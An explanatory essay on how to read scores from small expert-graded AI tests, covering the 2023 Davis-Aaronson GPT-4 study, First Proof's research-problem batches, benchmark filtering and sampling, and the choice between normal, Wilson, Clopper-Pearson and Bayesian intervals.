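# Small expert-graded AI evaluations: what they can show, what they cost, and how to weigh them against large automated benchmarks

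## Small expert-graded tests and the statistics needed to read them

An expert-graded evaluation is a test of an AI system in which people qualified in the subject read and mark every answer. Often the same people wrote the problems. In an automated benchmark, a program marks the answers by comparing them with a key, running the code that the system wrote, checking a formal proof or using another language model as a judge. Programs mark thousands of answers cheaply, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that tests built from specialised problems with trustworthy answers tend to hold tens or hundreds of problems because they are so expensive to make.

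Small expert-graded tests and large automated benchmarks both produce a score, such as 14 out of 20 or 84%. Whether readers can treat these scores alike, as they tend to, depends on how many problems each test had and how they were chosen.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 105 original science and math problems. As *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) describes, they ran the problems with each of two add-ons. Wolfram Alpha is a calculation engine with large databases of scientific facts, and Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. The two had opposite expectations. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI and excited by the technology, while Davis had often doubted the company's claims. Aaronson called the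 project an "adversarial collaboration" in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*.

Davis wrote two of the three sets. His 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems mostly need first-year physics and chemistry, with somewhat harder mathematics. Some of them are tedious, and none is deep. His 53 "Calculation-Free" questions call for a yes or no, a choice from a list or a sorted order. A person with a map and some general knowledge can answer them without pencil and paper. Aaronson wrote the 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems, which he meant to be interesting in themselves. One asks how long a person who fell into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would take to hit the singularity (about a minute).

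| Set | Author | Problems | Score with Wolfram Alpha | Score with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | Davis | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | Davis | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated Numerical | Aaronson | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The fractions come from partial credit. On the Calculation-Free set, random guessing would earn 22.6 points on average, so the scores there are weaker than they look.

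One of Aaronson's problems is to find the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible modulo 2 (about 0.289). Davis and Aaronson thought that even strong students would find it hard, but both versions of the system earned full marks on it. In one of Davis's questions, Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, and the task is to decide whether he can be telling the truth. He can, because the lake is much more than 100 miles long, but both versions answered no.

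The transcripts were more informative than the total scores. GPT-4 did best on problems that a single formula can solve. It did badly on problems that a person would solve by picturing the situation. For example, on eight multiple-choice questions about what an astronaut on the moon sees during an eclipse, it got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter. It also often failed on problems that combine several different calculations and on special relativity problems that need more than a standard formula.

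Much of the trouble arose in the interaction between GPT-4 and its tools. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without any plug-in, and then stopped trying. On the matrix problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator, and GPT-4 never requested a decimal. The correct answer to a problem Davis set about photons is an infinite average wavelength. Aaronson recounts that GPT-4 set up the integral properly and sent it to Wolfram Alpha, but then treated the correct result as its own error, apologised and tried again several times. The examiners gave that attempt 0.75 of a point, whereas a program matching answers to a key would have given it zero.

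Matching would also have missed faulty explanations that accompanied correct answers. In the Calculation-Free set, three answers with Wolfram Alpha and four with Code Interpreter earned the full point despite a wrong or nonsensical explanation. Reading the answers also exposed mistakes by the examiners. For example, GPT-4's solution to a radioactivity problem accounted for something that Davis had overlooked. The explanations are imperfect evidence of how a language model reached its answer, because it may describe a different method from the one it used. Davis and Aaronson trusted them mainly on the numerical problems, where getting the correct number nearly always requires a correct calculation.

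They called their sets "too small and too haphazard" to support statistically valid conclusions, and the scores "meaningless in themselves", since nobody could replicate the choice of problems. They wrote that even a perfect score for one version and abject failure by the other would hardly justify concluding that the first is better in general. The method allows detailed analysis of strengths and weaknesses, but it supports no statistical measure of confidence, and a test set large enough to support one would be expensive. Some of their broader judgments had less evidence behind them than the test results, as they acknowledged. They put the system at the level of a middling undergraduate without having tested any undergraduates, and they were confident that the plug-ins had made GPT-4 much stronger although they had run few tests of GPT-4 alone.

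Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, tested a newer OpenAI model on the same collection and found it significantly better, though still considerably short of perfect. It still often had trouble with spatial reasoning.

Models have since moved far beyond both results. In November 2026 a start-up announced that it had proved a conjecture about quantum computing, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, using an internal Claude model and its own harness, the software that calls a model repeatedly and assembles its work (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Later that month the mathematician Levent Alpöge reported a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Anthropic models, with 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved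 the Riemann Hypothesis*). The 2023 scores are out of date, but the method is still in use. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) used it to test eight models on 50 problems, 46 of them home-made, and one author checked all 400 answers by hand.

### What thousands of problems add

GSM8K, an automated benchmark, has 8,500 grade-school word problems, and a program marks an answer right if it matches the key exactly. *StatEval* (2025) has 22,262 textbook, examination and course problems in statistics alone. With this many problems, the luck of which ones were chosen barely affects the score, and because marking is automatic, anyone can cheaply rerun the test on a new model. However, most of the transcripts go unread.

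However, a test's size does not determine what its score measures. On their project page, Davis and Aaronson list other tests of GPT-4 with Code Interpreter from the same year. Anjun Zhou and colleagues added self-checking and a voting scheme and reached 84.3% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats chose 13 first-year problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism, ran each one ten times, took the most frequent answer and found all 13 correct. By comparison, the scores were 31% on Davis's numerical problems and 69% on Aaronson's. Self-checking, voting and repeated runs explain some of the spread, but not the gap between Davis's and Aaronson's problems, which were given to the same system in nearly the same way in the same summer and differ mainly in who wrote them.

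### The terms, with a school quiz

A few statistical terms help explain what has gone wrong. Suppose a teacher has a bank of 10,000 questions and a student can answer 60% of them. The teacher does not know this figure, so she estimates it by drawing 25 questions at random and marking the student's answers.

The *sample size*, written n, is 25. It counts problems, however long the answers run. The *proportion* is the share of the sample that the student gets right: 15 of 25 is 0.6, or 60%. Another draw might have brought 13 right answers or 18, and the *standard error* is the typical distance, over many such draws, between the score and the true 60%. For a proportion p it is

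√(p(1 − p)/n),

which here comes to √(0.6 × 0.4/25), about 0.098, or ten percentage points. Since n stands under the root, the teacher needs four times as many questions to halve the error. With 2,500 questions it would be one point, and that is the whole statistical advantage of a large benchmark.

A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The textbook method extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the teacher's score, which gives 41% to 79%. The 95% describes the method. If a thousand teachers each drew 25 questions and computed an interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true 60%. *Coverage* is the share that actually do. Bowyer and colleagues test the textbook method, which relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in their title), and find that on small sets its coverage is below 95% and other formulas do better.

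All of this depends on the teacher drawing by lot, because the standard error describes how much the result would vary if the teacher repeated the random draw.

### Too few problems, and haphazard problems

The quiz can be too small or too haphazard. If the teacher draws only five questions, the standard error grows to 22 points, and any valid interval covers most of the scale. That is disappointing, but the interval correctly reflects how little five questions can show, and she knows she can narrow it by drawing more.

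Now suppose she sets 25 of her favourite questions instead. The student again gets 15 right and the formula again gives 41% to 79%, but the range no longer means anything. A 95% interval is meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated random samples, and she did not sample at random. A colleague with other tastes would have set other questions, and no known probability connects either choice with the bank of 10,000. Setting 2,500 favourites would narrow the interval to two points on either side of the score, but the score might still be far from 60%.

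The 2023 results show how badly this can mislead. For the Code Interpreter version's score of 10 out of 32 on Davis's problems, the textbook formula gives a confidence interval of about 15% to 47%. The same version scored 69% on Aaronson's problems. The interval was calculated correctly, but it applies only to the sort of problems Davis would write, and Aaronson's are of a different sort.

Social scientists have faced this problem for longer, because they often study whoever is available. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, insist that the usual formulas depend on random sampling as "a matter of mathematical necessity", and they describe how researchers try to do without it. A researcher who has interviewed the women in one shelter for victims of abuse may treat them as the entire population. The figures then describe only those women, and no interval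 is needed. She may instead treat them as a random draw from all the shelters in the area, but this is a factual claim about how women come to be in that shelter, and it is almost certainly false because admission policies differ and family violence varies by season. Or she may treat them as a sample from all the residents whom similar circumstances could have produced. Nobody can list the members of such a population, and Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

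Each of these moves has a counterpart in AI testing. "GPT-4 scored 10 on these 32 problems" treats the set as the whole population, which is safe. Presenting the 32 as typical of first-year physics exams would be a factual claim, and a poor one, because Davis deliberately put together odd combinations. "All the problems that Davis might have written" is an imaginary population. *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020) recommends that researchers who cannot correct for how their data were collected should describe the data, state that they are not using inferential statistics, and argue for any wider conclusion on scientific grounds. Pollsters have a similar rule for surveys of volunteers. Langer (2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as saying that a margin of sampling error for such a survey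 "is misleading".

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, is more permissive. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across a broader universe of similar questions, and offers methods for computing an interval for either. The distinction is useful, and the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, as they should be. But the word "similar" assumes a lot when nobody drew the questions from that broader universe, and Berk and Freedman's objection then applies in full. The interval shows how far the score could move if the set were a random draw, but we still don't know how far the set is from being one.

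The same objection applies to large benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their problems. Another 12.3% took all their problems from datasets that were easy to get, and a further 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A benchmark of 10,000 problems chosen for convenience has a very small standard error, but the problems may have been selected as haphazardly as Davis's 32.

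Even when test problems are chosen haphazardly, we can still calculate how likely a system is to reach a given score by guessing. A system that guesses on yes-or-no questions has a 50% chance of getting each one right, however the questions were chosen. Six right answers out of seven do not rule out guessing, since a guesser does at least that well one time in sixteen. The 2023 test included twelve questions on whether three cities lie in clockwise or counterclockwise order. GPT-4 got five right with Wolfram Alpha and nine with Code Interpreter. This is not clear evidence that Code Interpreter was better, because a guesser would get nine or more right about 7% of the time.

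## What the chosen problems can stand for

Nearly every interpretation of a score depends on its *target population*, the wider set of problems that the designer wants the score to describe. The odds of a lucky guess are an exception, since they are the same wherever the questions came from. The designer has to name the target population before choosing any problems. If she waits until the scores are in, she could easily pick whichever population makes them sound important, or name none and let each reader imagine one.

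### Three possible targets

Suppose a system solves seven of ten research problems in mathematics. The designer may want the score to describe those ten problems alone, all the problems that the same authors might have written under the same instructions, or a real class of work, such as the lemmas that mathematicians prove in a year. The score is 70% in each case, but the uncertainty differs.

If the score only has to describe the ten problems, their selection adds no error. The graders may still make mistakes, and the system may do better or worse on another run. If pᵢ is the chance that the system solves problem i on a given run, the variance of its score on a fixed set of n problems is the sum of all the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by n². A system that always solves the same seven problems and always fails the other three scores exactly 70% on every run, so its variance is zero even though the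 set is small.

If the score is meant to represent all the problems the same authors might have written, the chance involved in which ten they wrote adds uncertainty too. The formula from the school quiz gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14 percentage points, but it treats the ten as a random sample from what Berk and Freedman call an imaginary population. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly across all similar questions. It also found that the textbook formula gives needlessly wide intervals when only the fixed set matters.

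For a score to represent a real class of work, the designer needs a *sampling frame*, a list of that work from which to draw problems at random. The designer can then compute the standard error from the random draw. A second error comes from the difference between the list and the full class of work, and it can't be estimated with statistics alone. Without a random draw, the designer has no formula for either error.

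### How First Proof chose its ten problems

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they have found but not published. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) chose ten problems between March and May 2026. They approached mathematicians in many fields, mostly in the United States for logistical reasons. Each problem had to require a nonstandard insight, and its contributor needed a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except over connections that retained no data, and not to work for AI companies during the project. They also wrote down in advance how new the argument was and how hard they thought the problem was.

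In the last week of April, the contributors tried their problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers wanted to be confident that a model could understand each problem, and that neither a standard approach nor a closely related published proof would solve it. They dropped two candidates at this stage. One reduced immediately to a published result, and for the other, a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the benchmark. The contributors could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available without data retention.

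An expert refereed each human proof. The organisers then picked the ten problems to balance fields, locations, and contributors' reports of difficulty and novelty. They set aside a smaller group of problems for an informal public experiment.

Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, describes the same process as a contributor, with about 20 candidate problems. Contributors reworded their questions to get the most out of the models, and one found that the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably. Gilbert's own problem mixed probability and graph theory. The models struggled with one step, but OpenAI was announcing results in combinatorics so quickly that models looked likely to manage that step soon, and the problem ended up in the public group.

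These rules select problems that invited mathematicians had recently solved, had not published and could prove in eight pages, and that several general-purpose models could not solve in half an hour in April 2026. Such problems are a narrow part of research mathematics, and nobody has measured whether they are easier or harder overall than the rest. Their short proofs make them easier than a list of open problems, but the demand for a nonstandard insight and the trial against current models make them harder than the routine steps in any long paper.

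A little algebra shows how much the exclusions could matter. If the rules exclude a share W of the target population, then

score on the target = (1 − W) × score on the part kept + W × score on the part excluded.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) applies this identity to the difference between two models, but it also holds for a single score. In the second batch, seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. If 70% were exactly right for all problems that satisfy the rules, and these made up half of the research problems a reader cares about, the overall figure could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on the excluded half. Testing a thousand more problems that satisfy the same rules would not narrow this range.

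One person's taste can shape a set just as strongly. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open. The best of five AI systems scored 3% and the others scored zero. Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective". He made one because the problems on the site vary hugely in difficulty, and many of those that AI has solved were obscure ones that yielded to well-known techniques. In an earlier experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a different system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in a formal language, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. The two percentages are almost equal, but solving 3% of a set chosen partly for difficulty is a very different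 achievement from solving 2.5% of whatever volunteers had formalised.

### Why a filtered score depends on the filter

Dropping candidate problems that current models can solve saves graders from reading answers to easy problems, but it also makes the scores depend on which models were used to filter. For example, models A and B might each solve 50 of 100 problems, with 25 in common. If the designer drops every problem that A solves, A scores 0 out of the remaining 50 and B scores 25. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores, although the two models did equally well on the original 100.

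The example assumes that A would give the same answers again, but a real model's answers vary from run to run, so it would recover some of the loss. Li studied benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models on a panel can solve. If the designer scores the same answers used for filtering, a model can never gain from being on the panel. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty for panel members carried over to answers they gave in another prompt format. When half of the panel came from one model family, other models in that family were at a small disadvantage too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had reported a similar effect across 18 models. Filtering against one model disproportionately hurt the scores of closely related models, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter.

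A filter based on one model can also leave in flaws that some stronger models can exploit. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options. Haiku picked the right one 38.3% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the options of some questions gave the answer away. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku guessed correctly in at least five of eight tries. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku's score from the options alone fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5%. After correcting for the models' tendency to favour certain answer positions, Ovcharov found that 14 of 18 outside models scored within about three points of chance. The other four did clearly better, with GPT-5.6 furthest ahead.

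With thousands of questions and models of widely different strength, however, filtering the questions can change the scores a lot while barely changing the ranking. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 questions to 7,262, partly by removing those that had become too easy. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the top three stayed the same and the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This offers little reassurance about a small test of research ability, because people usually quote the score rather than the ranking.

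First Proof's filter removed only two of about twenty candidates, both because of published results. If both had stayed and some system had solved them, nine of twelve problems would have had a passing solution instead of seven of ten. The filter had a larger effect on the starting point, since April's models had solved none of the ten. The result therefore shows how well stronger systems did a month later on problems those models had failed to solve. It doesn't estimate the share of research problems that AI can solve.

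### Why batches should stay separate

First Proof has run three batches of ten problems, but the organisers changed the rules each time, so the batches are hard to combine into one larger sample.

| | First batch (February 2026) | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
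| Judgment of answers | Informal discussion | Four verdicts, from essentially flawless to rejected | Scores from −1 to 1, with separate scores for exposition and attribution |

*First Proof* (2026) introduced the first batch as a preliminary effort, and the organisers did not grade the answers. In the second batch, they asked every system for ten solutions. For the third, mathematicians could submit problems with proofs of up to 12 pages (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026), and the organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one (First Proof press release, 2026). An answer counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or better, and one of the five systems declined half of the problems, scoring zero on each (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

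For a score near 50%, going from 10 problems to 20 cuts the standard error from 16 points to 11. Pooling the second and third batches would make the smaller figure misleading, because the problems come from different populations, one with proofs of up to eight pages and the other with proofs of up to twelve. The criterion for "solved" also differed between June and October, and the systems changed between the batches.

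These changes also make scores harder to compare over time. First Proof reported that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness, each solved two more problems in October than in June. The systems had no doubt improved, but a new set of ten problems could produce that gap by itself, since the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about two problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that comparisons across generations of models must account for changes in prompting, tools and computing budget. A cleaner test of progress would be to run June's systems on October's problems under October's rules. Running newer systems on June's problems would be less reliable, because the organisers published the solutions and the models may have seen them.

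Pooling batches makes sense when the organisers draw them all from the same list, under the same limits, and mark the answers the same way.

### A random sample without expert graders

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tests how models do on ordinary conjectures rather than on famous ones or those that a benchmark's designers pick. It uses OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from new mathematics papers. The study targets a real population, the conjectures that mathematicians posed in arXiv preprints, mostly from February 2026 onwards.

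To make the list, the researchers used a program to extract passages marked as conjectures and GPT-5 Mini to judge whether the paper's authors were posing each one as an open problem or only mentioning it as background. This left 3,030 conjectures from 1,675 papers. The researchers removed 769 because mathematics was not the paper's listed main subject, and a stronger model ruled out another 337 as not really open. The remaining 1,924 conjectures form the sampling frame.

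The researchers drew 200 papers at random from this list and then one conjecture at random from each. This keeps papers with many conjectures from dominating the sample, but it also makes a conjecture that is alone in its paper five times as likely to be chosen as one that shares its paper with four others. Anyone estimating the result for all 1,924 conjectures would therefore have to weight each answer by the number of conjectures in its paper.

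Three GPT models then worked in turn, each on the conjectures the previous one had left unresolved. They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which makes 125 resolutions for 200 conjectures, or 62.5%. The standard error is √(0.625 × 0.375/200), or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 69%. Because the researchers drew the sample at random, this interval is valid for the list they drew from. It is slightly too wide, because the list held at most 1,243 papers and the sample covers a good part of them. The usual correction for a list of N papers and a sample of n = 200 multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which reduces the margin from 7 points to about 6.

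However, the interval covers the share of conjectures for which the models *proposed* a resolution, and no expert checked the answers. A new instance of the same model reviewed each one and passed 84% of them, which would leave 105 of the 200, but it may repeat the solver's mistakes. The models resolved 56% of the sample if 90% of the proposals are correct, and 31% if half are. This uncertainty is much larger than the interval's 7 points on either side, and a larger sample would not reduce it. Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to take their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

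Even a correct answer may not settle the question the authors had in mind. One counterexample to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. In such cases the authors had probably forgotten to state a condition. The list also included conjectures that later preprints had already settled, and nine of the proofs concerned these.

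Experts would catch much of this, but they would have a lot to read. First Proof assigned at least two referees to each of its 39 solutions. At that rate, the 125 proposals would need at least 250 reports, from specialists in every field the random sample covered. OpenConjecture therefore lacks the reliable verdicts that First Proof has, although its problems represent a clear population and First Proof's ten do not.

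### Whether large benchmarks are better samples

Defenders of small handpicked sets can reply that large benchmarks are rarely random samples either. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone. Designers more often chose problems to cover a range of tasks they had defined (55.2% did so at least in part) or kept the problems that met a stated rule (46.2%). The review's example of what can go wrong is AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score on them does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

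Li measured the exclusions directly in ten widely used benchmarks, for tasks such as recommending products and searching text. Seven leave out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, and six of those leave out more than half. Li could not obtain the full population for the other three benchmarks. In five of the ten, the published rules did not fully account for what was missing.

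The rankings may still be right. Li checked this for WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict links between entries in WordNet, a database of English words. WN18RR covers 41,105 of 112,199 relevant entries, leaving out nearly two-thirds. When Li put the missing entries back, one of 15 comparisons between pairs of models changed direction. That reversal disappeared under another common metric, and also when Li reweighted the restored entries so that rare ones counted for less.

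The reply is therefore right about sampling, but the problem with small sets remains. Large benchmarks also have a practical advantage because outsiders can sometimes recover the full pool and test whether the exclusions mattered, as Li did with WordNet. Nobody can do this with ten handpicked problems unless the designer has kept the rejected ones.

### How to improve a small set

A designer who can afford only one or two dozen expert-graded problems can still choose them at random, because random selection takes almost no effort once she has a list.

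She should start by writing down the population in enough detail that two people would agree on whether a given problem belongs to it. "Research mathematics" is too vague for that, but she could write "lemmas with proofs of at most eight pages, from papers that members of these six departments finished this year."

The evaluator next lists many more candidate problems than the graders could handle. At this stage contributors need to supply only each problem's statement and the length of its proof, and they can write a full solution later if the problem is drawn. The confidence interval will then apply to the list. The evaluator still has to argue that the list resembles the population, but readers can inspect the list and dispute the argument.

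Then she draws problems at random within *strata*, groups such as fields or levels of difficulty that she wants to cover. This achieves the balance that First Proof's organisers reached by judgment, without anyone's taste deciding which problem represents a field. Suppose the list has 30 problems in algebra, 20 in analysis and 10 in combinatorics, and she can pay for the grading of 12. If she draws six, four and two, the plain average is a fair estimate for the whole list. If she wants an equally good view of each field, she can draw four from each, but she has to weight the results. A system that solves one of the four algebra problems, two in analysis and all four in combinatorics has solved 7 of 12, or 58%. But half the list is algebra, a third is analysis and a sixth is combinatorics, so the estimate for the whole list is ½ × 25% + ⅓ × 50% + ⅙ × 100%, or 46%.

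The designer should log every exclusion with its reason and date and, if a model did the filtering, the model's exact version. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the AI solutions that companies announce as "a numerator without a denominator", since nobody knows how many problems the systems tried. An evaluation with unrecorded exclusions has a similar gap. The log also lets the designer undo a filter. She can keep the problems that current models solve as a separate stratum and send a few to the graders. If these problems make up 30% of the list, and a new system solves all of those in the sample and 40% of the harder ones, its estimated score on the list is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 40%, or 58%, compared with 40% on the filtered set alone.

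Random sampling is sometimes impossible, for instance when only a handful of people can write the problems. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected their problems and, if they did not sample at random, to discuss how far their conclusions extend. For a set like First Proof's, that means publishing the selection rules next to the score and making no claims about problems the rules exclude.

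## How much ten, thirty or a hundred problems can show

If the designer draws her problems at random from a list, the problems are unrelated to each other, and the graders make no mistakes, then the score can differ from the system's *true rate* only by chance in which problems she drew. The true rate is the share of the whole list that the system would solve.

### Four intervals for one score

Let n be the number of problems, k the number that the system solved, and p = k/n its score. The textbook method from the school quiz is the *normal-approximation interval*:

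p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the scores from many large random samples form a bell curve around the true rate. For 9 out of 10, it runs from 71% to 109%, and a score above 100% is impossible. For 10 out of 10 or 0 out of 10, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which wrongly implies that ten problems are enough to know the true rate exactly. Both faults arise because the formula uses the observed score in place of the unknown true rate.

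The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, avoids this substitution. It contains every true rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, with the standard error worked out from θ itself:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a score of 9 out of 10, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. Its midpoint is 79%, below the observed 90%, because the formula shifts it towards 50%, roughly as if the system had tried four more problems and solved two of them. With hundreds of problems, the shift hardly matters.

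The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. If a system solves k problems, the lower limit is the true success rate at which it would solve k or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would solve k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 9 problems solved out of 10, the interval is 55% to 99.7%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are wide.

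The fourth method is Bayesian. It treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test and updates this belief with the result, which produces a *Beta posterior*, the distribution

Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

The range between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a *credible interval*. Given the starting belief, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it, which is what many readers wrongly think a confidence interval means. For 9 out of 10, the credible interval is 59% to 98%, almost the same as Wilson's.

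The choice of interval method matters with only ten problems. If a system's true rate is 90%, it will solve all ten of ten random problems 35% of the time, and the normal-approximation interval will then be the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. Over all possible scores, that interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson and Beta intervals and 99% for Clopper-Pearson. Wilson's coverage is slightly below the nominal 95% here because the method is itself an approximation, and at some other true rates its coverage is above 95%.

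### The case for and against the normal approximation

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 test results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 problems. This gave them 80,000 results with known true rates. For every result, they computed the intervals being compared at nominal coverage levels from 80% to 99.5%. They repeated the whole simulation five times.

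Even with 100 problems, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers thousands of times to see how much the score varies, also did poorly. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta, either of which takes a line or two of code.

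Much of the shortfall comes from intervals of zero width, which the normal approximation produces when the score is 0 or n. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all scores from 0 to n, and a score of 0 or n occurs in 2 of every n + 1 tests. On ten problems that is 18% of tests, so the normal approximation could not exceed 82% coverage even if all its other intervals contained the true rate. On 100 problems it is 2%, which accounts for most of the gap between 92.5% and 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in a 20-question test of tool use, along with others that extended beyond the range of possible scores.

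The simulation favours the Beta method because it drew the true rates from the same even spread that the method assumes, which guarantees that the method's average coverage is right. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated systems that tend to do well or badly, without changing the method's assumption, and found that its coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation. They advise against replacing the even spread with an evaluator's own expectations about a model, because these are hard to justify and could bias the result.

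They were partly answering Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which had proposed the normal approximation as the standard for language-model tests. At the time, most reports printed the highest score in bold and gave no estimate of error. Miller proposes printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, comparing models question by question, and calculating before a test whether it is large enough to detect the difference of interest. Miller assumes that the questions are a random sample from an unseen "super-population" and considers the central limit theorem sufficient for any test with "a large number of questions".

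Miller uses two invented models to show why it helps to report margins of error. The first model leads by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 questions, and the interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. The second model leads by 3.1 points on a test of 164 questions, but this larger lead could be luck, because the interval runs from 1.0 points in the first model's favour to 7.2 in the second's.

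The disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is narrow. Their full title limits the warning to tests with "Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints", and they accept that every score needs an error bar and that the normal approximation works well with thousands of questions. They decline to name an exact size at which it becomes safe, and they are right to, because that size depends on the score. For 60 out of 100, the normal approximation gives 50% to 70% and Wilson gives 50% to 69%. For 98 out of 100, the normal approximation gives 95% to 101% and Wilson gives 93% to 99%. The approximation needs a fair number of both successes and failures, and a strong system may fail only two problems in a hundred. Wilson takes no extra work and agrees with the normal approximation on large sets, so an evaluator has little reason to use anything else for a single score.

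### Five systems on ten problems

In October 2026, First Proof gave the ten problems of its third batch to five systems. According to First Proof, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran without a harness, and the other four systems were harnesses: ProofCouncil, which calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; MerLean, which calls two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Siege, which runs Claude Opus 5.5; and Humanize, which runs Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how many problems each system solved, as given in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, with the four 95% intervals.

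| System | Solved | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 71–109% | 60–98% | 55–99.7% | 59–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 42–98% | 40–89% | 35–93% | 39–89% |
| MerLean | 4 of 10 | 10–70% | 17–69% | 12–74% | 17–69% |
| Siege | 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% | 11–61% |
| Humanize | 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–31% | 0.2–28% |

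These intervals treat the ten problems as a random sample, which they were not, so they show only the error that so few problems would cause under the best conditions. That error alone is large enough that GPT-6 Astra's true rate could be anywhere from well under half to nearly nine-tenths.

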